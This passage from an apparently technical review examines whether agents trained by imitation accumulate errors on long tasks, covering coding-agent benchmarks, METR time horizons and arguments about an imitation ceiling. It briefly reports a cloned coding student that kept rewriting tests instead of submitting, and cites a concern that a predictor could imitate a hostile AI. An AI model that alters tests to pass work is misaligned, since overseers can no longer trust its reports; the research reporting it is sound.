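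| Terminal-Lego 32B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6, 69.4% | 8,100, about 4 turns | passed tests | 15.5% |
| Nemotron-Terminal 8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | over 254,000 | – | 13.0% |
| Terminal-Universe 27B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | 32,000 | passed a verifier | 41.6% → 52.8% |
| CUA-SWE 27B | its own benchmark | – | – | – | 11.1% → 33.3% |

### The gap between student and teacher

No student in the table matches its teacher, but the gap varies widely. SWE-Lego and SWE-Hero use the same teacher and harness. At 32B, SWE-Lego scores 17.0 points below the teacher and SWE-Hero 7.4 points below. SWE-Hero trained on about 17 times as many runs, and its base model started with a much lower score.

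SWE-Next and SWE-Hero use the same 7B and 14B base models, and their main teachers are about equally strong, but SWE-Hero scores 35 points higher at 7B and 31 points higher at 14B. The extra recordings can't explain the whole gap, because SWE-Hero's students could also read 128,000 tokens at once and take 100 steps per task, against about 32,000 tokens and 40 steps for SWE-Next's. Still, a developer who had seen only SWE-Next's 17.4% at 7B might have wrongly concluded that a model of that size can't learn this work by imitation.

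Ludwig and colleagues also tested the teacher and the 32B student with and without code execution. Runs without it are about half as long, so comparing the two settings gives a rough idea of how the gap between teacher and student changes with run length.

| Test | Teacher | Student | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, reading only | 59.4% | 57.7% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, running code | 69.6% | 62.2% | 7.4 |
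| SWE-bench Multilingual, reading only | 44.3% | 42.2% | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, running code | 54.7% | 44.1% | 10.6 |

The student nearly equals the teacher when both can only read code. Being able to run it raises the teacher's score by about 10 points on each benchmark, but the student's by only 4.5 and 1.9. Drift would produce this pattern, and the gap widens faster than it would if the student made extra mistakes at a constant rate. On SWE-bench Verified, the student succeeds 97% as often as the teacher in the shorter runs. If every turn carried the same small risk of a mistake that made the run fail, the student would succeed about 94% as often in runs twice as long and score about 66%, but it scored 62.2%.

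However, the student trained on 23 times as many recordings without execution as with it, so it had far less opportunity to learn how the teacher uses test results. That alone could explain the wider gap. Training on equal numbers of both kinds would separate the two explanations, but nobody has published that experiment.

Scores also improve more slowly with data than the theory for an ideal student suggests. Ludwig and colleagues trained a 14B student on reading-only runs from 4,000 pull requests and then from 150,000, and its score rose from 42.1% to 49.1%. For a student that can represent a randomly acting expert exactly, Foster and colleagues' bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, which would be about a sixfold reduction here. The gap to the teacher's reading-only score shrank less than twofold, from 17.3 points to 10.3. That doesn't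 refute a worst-case bound, but one would expect slow progress if a 14B model can't fully represent a teacher more than thirty times its size.

Song, Huang and colleagues saw their student model's score flatten after about 48,000 of 60,000 training samples, and they call this a saturation point for behavior cloning. Their filtered set has about 12,600 runs, and they trained on it five times, for a total of roughly 60,000 samples. If their count includes the repeats, the plateau comes from repeated training on the same runs and is weak evidence about how much new runs would help.

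The students seem able to solve many of the tasks they fail. When SWE-Hero's students tried every task 32 times, the 7B, 14B and 32B versions solved 76.0%, 78.4% and 79.8% of tasks at least once, but 50.0%, 57.4% and 60.1% on an average attempt. The larger students solved only slightly more tasks at least once, but they solved them more reliably. Some of the extra successes from repeated attempts could be luck, because a wrong patch has more chances to pass imperfect tests.

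### Strong teachers with weak students

The gap between teacher and student scores is a poor measure of drift when the teachers differ. Yang and colleagues compared four teachers on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest but produced the worst students, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lowest and produced the best. The 32B student trailed its teacher by 54 points with Claude and 19 with DeepSeek, even though both students started from the same model and copied runs on the same tasks.

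Claude's runs averaged 3.8 turns and DeepSeek's averaged 7.3. DeepSeek tended to inspect a file or folder before changing it. Yang and colleagues found that 13.4% of DeepSeek's actions followed a look at the same place, compared with 2.5% of Claude's. When they removed DeepSeek's inspections from the training loss, the 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. In a more careful test that removed equal numbers of turns, removing inspections that prepared a later action lowered the score by 3.4 points, while removing random turns lowered it by 1.5.

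A plausible reason is that Claude can choose the right command without first inspecting the environment, while a 32B student can't. The student then has to imitate choices without having the basis for them, which is also the problem with recordings that omit the expert's reasoning. A cautious teacher's transcript includes the basis for each action, so the student can use it too.

Another of their results counts against the idea that recordings with more mistakes and repairs make better training data. For each of 1,100 hard tasks, they compared DeepSeek's shortest successful run with its longest. The long runs had more turns with errors, 3.8 against 2.7, but the 32B student trained on them scored 12.7%, against 13.9% for the one trained on the short runs. The difference is small, and the runs differed in length as well as in mistakes, so this is only weak evidence. The students did seem to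 learn a way of working, since a 32B student trained on only 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs scored 16.1%, slightly above the student trained on 8,100 successful Claude runs. The 8B student trained on the failed runs scored only 3.5%.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

*SWE-Master* gives the clearest measure of what reinforcement learning adds, because it reports scores for the same students before and after that stage. The cloned students made four attempts at each training task, with up to 150 turns per attempt. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed all the tests, or 0.5 if the patch passed but the student ran out of turns, tokens or time before submitting. Reinforcement learning raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 27.6% to 33.4% for the 4B student (29 more tasks) and from 57.8% to 61.4% for the 32B student (18 more tasks).

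The half reward was needed because the cloned student had trouble stopping. Early in this stage, about a fifth of runs used up their budget, often while the student kept writing and changing tests, and 24.3% of those runs had already fixed the issue. When such runs received no reward, training collapsed. This failure resembles the file-reading loops in the yamllint run, except that here the student had already fixed the issue.

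After reinforcement learning, the 32B student averaged about 111 turns per task, up from 94, and many of its runs lasted 120 to 140 turns. When Song, Huang and colleagues varied the turn limit from 25 to 150, the student stayed ahead of its earlier version and made better use of the higher limits, though both leveled off after about 125 turns. The gain therefore goes together with longer runs, but Song, Huang and colleagues don't break it down by task length, and spending more turns on the same issues doesn't show that the student can handle longer ones.

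Much of the gain also disappears when each student gets eight attempts per task and a separate model chooses the best patch. The student trained with reinforcement learning then scored 70.8% and the cloned one 70.2%. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have raised the chance of success on the first try, which matters for long tasks, where an agent may not get a second one.

More imitation can raise scores about as much as rewards do. SWE-Hero 32B, trained without rewards, scored 62.2%, while the SWE-Master student, trained with rewards from the same base model, scored 61.4%. Their harnesses and turn limits differ, so the 0.8-point gap isn't meaningful, but rewards gave no clear advantage at this scale. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *SETA* lists scores of 4.9% and 6.7% for two 8B agents trained with reinforcement learning, and 13.0% for the 8B agent cloned from over 254,000 runs.

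These comparisons may understate the gains from reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues keep supervised fine-tuning short because they report that very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from rewards. A student trained for the best possible imitation score may therefore be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026), a training method for computer-use agents, adds reinforcement learning "to break through the capability plateau" left by imitation, and its stated aims also include better decisions over long tasks. Developers who train agents evidently expect a plateau, but this doesn't show that one has been measured.

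### More recordings against corrections

SWE-Lego's 8B student scored 42.2% with plain cloning, against 29.8% for Li and colleagues' 8B student with turn-by-turn mixing, although the two base models were about equally capable. SWE-Lego used at least seven times as many recordings, a teacher sixteen times as large, and a different harness.

The results at 32B are similar. Lauffer and colleagues' best student, trained with expert corrections, reached 40.0%, while SWE-Lego reached 52.6% and SWE-Hero 62.2% without corrections. Within each correction study, students trained on on-policy data scored 4 to 6 points higher than cloned ones. Between studies, the number of recordings and the choice of teacher changed scores by 10 to 20 points. A developer with few recordings would probably gain more by collecting more of them than by adding corrections.

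Corrections may still matter when recordings are plentiful, because they target errors that remain after cloning, and nobody has tried them on an agent as good as SWE-Hero. If the wider gap in runs that execute code is a sign of drift, corrections should close more of it than an equal number of extra recordings would.

### Short tasks and borrowed skill

These scores are weak evidence about long tasks. Tao and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the number of turns in a run and the resolve rate, but runs are often long because the agent is already failing. Their failure analysis is more useful. After the first pass through the training data, 35% of the student's failures came from running out of turns. By the fourth pass, most came from wrong fixes or from looking in the wrong place. So at this task length, better imitation largely removed the failures from running out of turns,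 which look most like drift.

A small gap between student and teacher at 40 turns can also grow into a large one at 400. SWE-Hero 32B succeeds 89% as often as its teacher when it can run code. If the 11% shortfall came from a constant added risk of failure per turn, the student would succeed only about a third as often as its teacher on tasks ten times as long. The ratio would stay at 89% if the shortfall came instead from a fixed share of tasks that the student can't do at any length.

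Singhal and colleagues also tested their models on DeepSWE, a harder benchmark of long tasks. Nemotron 3.5 Super solved 15.7% of it, compared with 74.3% of SWE-bench Verified. A constant rate of fatal errors would produce that drop if the tasks were about six times as long, but DeepSWE tasks are also harder at each step. Midtraining raised the DeepSWE score from 11.7% to 15.7%, a relative gain of about a third, while adding only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the score on long tasks was still rising with more imitation. *Terminal-Universe* found a similar improvement on tasks whose requirements accumulate over several rounds, where the strictest score rose from 6.3 to 20.1.

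Test results also shape most of the training data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that three widely used sets of coding trajectories keep only runs whose patch passed the tests. SWE-Hero achieved high scores without this filter, and *SWE-Prime* argues that success alone doesn't show whether a run is worth copying.

Most of the teachers probably got part of their skill from reinforcement learning, since Song, Huang and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the usual way to train coding agents. An experiment by Singhal and colleagues suggests how much recordings from such teachers matter. Midtraining a 30B model on human-made software data alone raised its SWE-bench Verified score by less than one point, compared with the same fine-tuning without midtraining. Adding a small share of recorded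 agent runs to the midtraining data raised the score by another 3.0 points.

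## How success falls with task length in the strongest agents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how the success of the strongest models from the leading developers changes as tasks get longer. These models learned partly from rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about imitation, but they can be used to test whether failures accumulate over a long task.

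### Time horizons

METR introduced the *50% time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Length means how long a skilled person takes, not the agent's own running time, which is usually several times shorter.

The current set has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

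$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes on the original set of tasks. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. It also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

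The warning reflects a shortage of long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none takes longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of them, there is little data for fitting the falling part of the curve. Even below the limit, the confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. The figures apply only to this kind of work. In another note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

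### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves: an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute that a person would need. Success then decays exponentially, like a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a half-life of one hour passes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This is LeCun's $(1-e)^n$ argument with $n$ counting minutes of human work instead of tokens.

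A constant failure rate is compatible with the classic theory of compounding error, since a student that errs equally often at every step and never recovers would produce one. If the agent's history drifted so that earlier errors made later ones more likely, the failure rate would rise as the task went on.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is a simple test of whether the fatal error rate changes during a task. With a constant rate, the ratio is $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.8$, or about 3.1. A rising rate makes it smaller. The imaginary student whose fatal error rate climbed by 0.05 percentage points per turn would have an 80% horizon of about 30 turns and a 50% horizon of about 53, a ratio of only 1.8. A falling rate makes the ratio larger, because an agent that survives the early part of a task is likely to finish it.

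A standard formula from survival analysis, the Weibull curve, covers all three cases:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ the direction in which the failure rate moves.

| Shape $k$ | Failure rate as the task goes on | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | rises | 1.8 |
| 1 | stays constant | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | falls | 4.1 |
| 0.6 | falls | 6.6 |
| 0.37 | falls steeply | 21 |

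The measured ratios are above the 3.1 expected from a constant failure rate, which suggests that the rate falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough to 3.1 given the noise. The ratio was between 4 and 6 across the models in METR's original study. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a ratio of about 10.

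Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and 0.37 for the people who attempted the tasks. Hamilton took this to mean that agents don't accumulate errors as they work and may even get more reliable. The analysis convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026. Ord adds in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the shape barely changed from one generation of models to the next. Newer models improved by having a lower failure rate at every task length.

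These results are weaker evidence against compounding drift in the best agents than they appear, because a ratio above 3.1 can also come from the way METR fits its curve and from differences between tasks.

### What else widens the ratio

Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The fitted curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so a handful of them flattens it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon dropped from about 10 to a little over 4.

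Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. After a rough correction for this noise, Opus 4.6 has horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6. METR also tried giving all models the same steepness, which makes the ratio about 5 for every model and predicted results on held-out tasks better than fitting each model's steepness separately. The extreme ratio for Opus 4.6 is therefore probably largely an artefact of the fitting, though none of these corrections alone brings it down to 3.1.

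Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its failure rate stays constant within each task, but its 80% horizon would be about 43 minutes and its 50% horizon about 3.9 hours, a ratio of 5.5. Among longer tasks, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so its successes come mostly from the easy ones and its average failure rate appears to fall.

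Real tasks do differ this much. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks get hardly any harder for models as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

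Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any curve of METR's form with $\beta$ of 1 or less could come from tasks whose failure rates are constant but differ from task to task. If difficulty varies in the same way at every length, the curve is compatible with any Weibull shape $k$ that is at least as large as $\beta$. Opus 4.6's ratio of 10 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.6, so its failure rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising, and measuring the curve more accurately wouldn't show which.

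### Running the same task twice

Zhao's alternative is to look at how often an agent passes the same task twice. Suppose its failure rate is constant within a task. Two runs at a one-hour task then carry the same total risk as one run at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. The share of one-hour tasks that the agent passes both times should equal the share of two-hour tasks that it passes once. If the failure rate rises within a task, the second hour of the long task is more dangerous than a fresh first hour, so double passes on the short tasks will be more common than that. In general,

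$$P(\text{both runs pass at length } t) = S\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

and the relation allows for tasks of unequal difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

A rough check on GPT-5's results favors a rising failure rate over a constant one. If GPT-5 passed half its attempts on each task with mixed results, it would pass about 50% of attempts overall and pass the same task twice about 42% of the time. Zhao's fitted slope for GPT-5, 1.11, gives a success rate of about 32% at twice its horizon. With a constant failure rate, double passes could not be more common than successes at twice the horizon.

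Zhao's full analysis gives the same result for each of the five strongest models in METR's original data, with 95% intervals that exclude both a constant and a falling rate. It uses pairs of runs that METR launched at different times, since runs launched together might share a fault. In the newer, larger data, the result held for three of the five strongest models with enough such pairs. But when Zhao used all pairs and kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the effect was no longer clear for any of the ten strongest models there. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate.

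These results should carry only moderate weight. Zhao's preprint has a single author, and AI assistants did much of its mathematical derivation, which Zhao then checked. A more basic problem is that METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If longer tasks are also harder for agents per minute, the analysis would find a rising failure rate even in agents that don't drift. So little evidence remains that failure rates fall, and the evidence that they rise is suggestive but can't distinguish drift from greater task difficulty.

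### Repeating one easy step

An experiment can hold difficulty fixed by making a long task out of identical steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the dictionary and the words, so the model needed neither outside knowledge nor a plan.

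Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest two were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have an even chance of completing about 69. Every model's accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. Larger models lasted longer, though their first-turn accuracy was no better.

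Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as right if the model added the correct number to whatever total came before. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, but the loss was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Mistakes in the history lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the share of mistakes. This effect was no weaker in larger models, including those with more than 200 billion parameters.

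Sinha and colleagues call the effect *self-conditioning*. It is nearly pure covariate shift. The step, the rules and the length of the text all stay the same, and the model does worse only because its history resembles the work of someone who makes mistakes. The effect probably has the same cause as repetition loops, since a series of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Under these conditions, the number of mistakes grows faster than the length of the run, as the classic theory describes. The task is very artificial, however. Nothing in the running total reveals a mistake, while a coding agent gets error messages and test results that can. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning is also a significant cause of failure in more realistic tests, including the WebShop store.

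By contrast, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of mistakes in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could handle in a single turn. When given several words at once, large models that answered directly could add no more than six with at least 80% accuracy. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

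How quickly success falls also depends on how one mistake affects later steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 runs on generated tasks, found that success falls geometrically with length, which fits a constant failure rate. Success fell fastest on a task where the model edits a code step by step, so that one misapplied edit spoils everything after it. It fell more slowly on bookkeeping tasks, and for the strongest models it fell slowest on a task about following references. These differences between tasks were almost as large as those between models. This matches the role of recoverability in the theory, although the tasks surely differ in other ways as well.

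### Longer tasks in four settings

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to extend the controlled approach to more realistic work with a benchmark called HORIZON. They began with short tasks involving websites, an operating system, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms, then lengthened them by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks into one. They define a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't count toward it.

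The two agents tested, built on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, succeeded less often as tasks got longer in all four settings. Success typically held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. On websites the drop came when tasks were only slightly longer, while in the operating system and the databases the agents kept a moderate success rate for longer. Wang and colleagues give exact figures for the robot arms.

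| Length of the robot task | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If the longest tasks were four copies of the shortest, and the agent had to get all of them right, GPT-5-mini would succeed about 74% of the time and Claude about 86%. Their actual success rates fall much further. This is more plausibly because the models can't plan longer sequences of movements than because errors compound, since in this setting the agent lists all its movements in advance and the simulator then carries them out. The agent never sees the result of a movement, so its earlier mistakes can't mislead it through what it observes. Men and colleagues found a similar failure in artificial planning tasks, where success collapsed beyond the lengths seen in training. All the reported percentages are multiples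 of 1/27, which suggests that each is based on only 27 attempts.

The web and operating-system results have a different weakness. Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a baseline run. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will often pass such a run by luck, so part of the later decline would have appeared even at the original task length. Some of the lengthened web tasks also combine unrelated requests. In one, the agent had to find out what customers thought of a brush and then report the totals of two different orders. METR wouldn't count such a task as long, because several people could do its parts at the same time.

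Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures into seven types, with a language model reading the transcripts.

- **Environment**: a page changes or a command fails, and the agent doesn't notice.
- **Instruction**: the agent misreads an ambiguous request or misses one of its conditions.
- **Planning error**: the agent chooses the wrong steps or takes them in the wrong order.
- **History error accumulation**: a small mistake survives and distorts later steps.
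- **False assumption**: the agent relies on something it never checked.
- **Catastrophic forgetting**: the agent ignores an earlier constraint that is still in its context.
- **Memory limitation**: the history outgrows the space available, and information drops out.

The first four made up 72.5% of the failures. Only history error accumulation describes compounding error directly. In one database example, an early table wrongly included deleted records, and every later analysis reused it. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgetting dominate as tasks get longer, but their main chart compares failure types across the four settings, not across task lengths. The labels are also uncertain. On samples of 40 runs, the model's labels matched one human reader's more closely than two human readers' labels matched each other, and a single run can show several failure types.

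Success can fall with task length for reasons other than drift, such as forgetting. If an agent follows the expert perfectly for 200 turns and then overlooks an instruction from turn 1, earlier mistakes did not cause the failure.

### Reinforcement learning as a confound

None of these results shows that an agent trained only by imitation can avoid compounding error. The models with horizons of hours all come from developers that use reinforcement learning heavily, including on tasks that require many steps. That training gives a model practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which behavior cloning doesn't provide. If Opus 4.6 can handle a 12-hour task, we can't tell from its horizon whether imitation, reinforcement learning or both made that possible.

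The confound also weakens the evidence that imitation fails. Self-conditioning in a model that answers directly may not come from imitation alone, because instruction-tuned models have usually had some training with rewards. The two models in the robot-arm results were also trained partly by reinforcement learning, and they still failed nearly all of the longest tasks.

METR's data include GPT-2 and davinci-002, two OpenAI models trained only to predict text, but both are far too weak to reveal anything about long tasks. Hamilton considers the fit for GPT-2 uninterpretable. The evidence for the cloned coding agents is their scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which can't be converted into time horizons. An imitation-only agent's curve on METR's tasks would be much more informative, particularly alongside the same model's curve after reinforcement learning.

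Comparisons between older and newer models don't isolate the effect of rewards either. METR read about 60 failed runs in its original study and found that models had become much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Over the same period, developers used more reinforcement learning, but they also improved pretraining and gave models more time to reason.

The contrast between reasoning and direct answers in the running-total experiment comes closer to isolating it. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models away from continuing the text in the most likely way and toward getting the task right. Or the models may have ignored the history, since they reasoned about each turn afresh without referring back to earlier answers. The second explanation is supported by the fact that self-conditioning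 also weakened, with no change in training, when Sinha and colleagues deleted the earlier turns for models that answered directly. An imitation-only student might therefore learn to reason about each turn afresh by copying the reasoning of a model that does so. Fine-tuning a purely pretrained model on such reasoning, and then planting mistakes in its history, would test this directly.

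## Arguments over whether imitation alone has a capability ceiling

Nobody has published a success curve for a strong imitation-only agent on long tasks, so the dispute over a ceiling rests largely on argument. Some writers think drift sets a fixed limit, while others think it only makes long tasks harder to learn. Others place the limit at the demonstrator's skill, and still others think a good enough predictor can exceed that skill.

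### Drift as a ceiling

LeCun's argument is the best-known case for a fixed limit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's forum post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) agrees with LeCun and gives a version of the argument in terms of covariate shift. The commenter grants that a model may predict the next token of human text far better than any person could, but argues that it still can't write text of unlimited length, because each token it generates moves its input a little further from anything a person wrote.

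For agents, this argument depends on two premises. The first is that a student learns to recover from errors only by training on its own states. The testbench experiment is evidence against a claim that strong, because the student learned some recovery from copying the teacher's revisions, though less than it learned from practice.

The second premise is that the student's input gets steadily less familiar. One reply in the same thread points out that prompts are unfamiliar too, since almost nothing in the training data resembles a prompt given to a new model. But the model chooses its own words to be probable, so errors might become rarer as an answer gets longer. Another reply proposes a test in which a model plays several games of chess in a row. If drift accumulates, the later games should be worse and contain more illegal moves.

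Another commenter had tried playing chess with ChatGPT. When asked whether its move was legal, the model almost never changed its answer, but when told the move was illegal, it apologized and chose another. This is one person's experience with an early model, but it fits the finding that noticing a mistake and fixing it are separate skills.

The argument for a ceiling is stronger if it is based on the student's limits. Some of a student's mistakes are its own, so an expert's recordings can't cover them all, and a misspecified student, one that can't fully represent the expert's policy, keeps making some of them. But this ceiling applies only to that particular student, and a larger one would have a higher ceiling.

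### Drift as a price

If every error is final and errors strike independently at a rate of $\epsilon$ per turn, an agent succeeds on half of its tasks at the length $H$ where $(1-\epsilon)^H = 0.5$. This gives

$$H_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\epsilon}$$

An agent that errs on 1% of turns reaches 69 turns, and one that errs on 0.5% reaches 138. Halving the error rate doubles the reachable length, and the formula sets no lower limit on the error rate. The table gives results under other assumptions.

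| What the errors are like | Turns reached at 50% success | After halving the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per turn, all final | 69 | 138 |
| 1% per turn, and the agent repairs four in five | 346 | 693 |
| Start near zero and rise by 0.05 points per turn, all final | 53 | 74 |
| 1% per turn, all final, and 40% of tasks contain a step the agent can never do | 18 | 36 |
| As above, but with 60% of tasks | never reaches 50% | never reaches 50% |

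An agent that repairs four errors in five goes as far as one that makes a fifth as many errors, so demonstrations of recovery are worth having. If errors compound, as in the third row, halving the error rate lets an agent handle tasks only about 40% longer. Progress is then slower but still has no fixed limit. The last row does have a ceiling, but it comes from missing skill and would be there without any drift.

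Longer tasks may still require more data than a developer can collect. If the error rate falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, doubling the task length takes twice as much data. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square root, doubling takes four times as much. The one comparison available for coding agents looks worse than either. When Ludwig and colleagues trained a 14B student on about 37 times as many pull requests, its gap to the teacher shrank by a factor of only 1.7. If per-step error fell that slowly, halving it would take more than a hundred times as many recordings, and a developer might run out after doubling the task length once or twice.

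This is the best reply in favor of a ceiling, but it holds the student's size fixed. Larger students, better teachers and more pretraining on software all raised scores in the experiments described earlier. The estimate is also based on two data points and treats a gap in benchmark scores as an error rate.

### The demonstrator's skill as the limit

A different argument holds that imitation would reach a limit even without drift. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda for training agents from human feedback, Leike and colleagues (2018) write that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. They expected imitation to be uncompetitive in the long run but perhaps good enough for research assistants that help with other alignment work. Cohen and Hutter (2020) make a similar argument in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They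 recommend an agent that plans for the worst over one that imitates, partly because the first might outperform its human mentors, though they call that part of their case informal.

The claim that imitation cannot outperform the expert holds exactly for a perfect imitator that samples its actions from the probabilities it learned, which is why Foster and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the expert.

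But when the recordings come from many people, it is less clear which expert sets the limit. A model trained on the web has seen code by both beginners and experts, and a prompt can make it continue in the style of either. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) study this way of steering a predictor, called conditioning. They hope that careful prompts can safely draw out abilities up to those of the most capable human or group of humans conceivable, a much higher limit than the skill of a typical writer.

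Beyond that point, they argue, the model will stop predicting people. In 1990, a good predictor asked to continue an exceptionally strong chess game would have predicted the moves of a human grandmaster. In 2022, it would have predicted the moves of a chess program. Similarly, if developers ask for work that no human could do, the model may predict what a powerful AI would write, and that AI might be hostile. Their limit concerns what developers can obtain safely, not what the model can produce.

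For coding agents, the demonstrator is usually another model, so the limit rises whenever a better teacher appears. A student can also outperform its teacher if the training examples are selected for quality. The student that wrote testbenches learned only from the teacher's good work, and its first drafts were better than the teacher's.

### Predictors that exceed their sources

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues against the demonstrator limit. He thinks the difficulty of predicting the next word of everything on the internet is plainly not capped at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

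An example from the comments shows why. Some web pages explain RSA, a method of encryption, by working through a case in which the writer multiplies two large primes and prints the product, perhaps followed by the primes. The writer only has to multiply, but a model predicting the primes from the product has to factor it, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for numbers of the size used in practice. Log loss would keep rewarding the model for getting better at factoring long after it had surpassed the writer, and the model would show this ability when generating text, because the correct continuation of the page is the correct factors.

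The commenter offered this example as an objection, since no real model will learn to do it. Others objected that we can infer little about what a trained network will do from the best possible score on its training objective. Yudkowsky answered that the post disputed a narrower claim, that training on human text can't give a model abilities its human sources lack. The argument succeeds against that claim. It removes a reason for believing in a ceiling at human level, but it doesn't show how far above that level a network of a given size could get.

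The argument applies more weakly to supervised fine-tuning on recorded agent runs, because it depends on text whose writer knew something that the reader has to infer. In a recorded run, the expert mostly chose each command from the same history that the student sees. Tool outputs are harder to guess, but developers usually leave them out of the loss. Pretraining on web text and build logs does reward a model for predicting this kind of hard-to-guess text.

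A chess experiment shows a modest version of the effect. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three models with 50 million parameters each on games from the website Lichess. One model's games came only from players rated up to 1000, and the other two had caps of 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the text of the games one character at a time, and were never given a board or the players' ratings. They then played 300 games each against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, to get ratings of their own.

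The results depended on the *temperature*, which controls how a model turns probabilities into a choice. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities as learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Near 0, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%.

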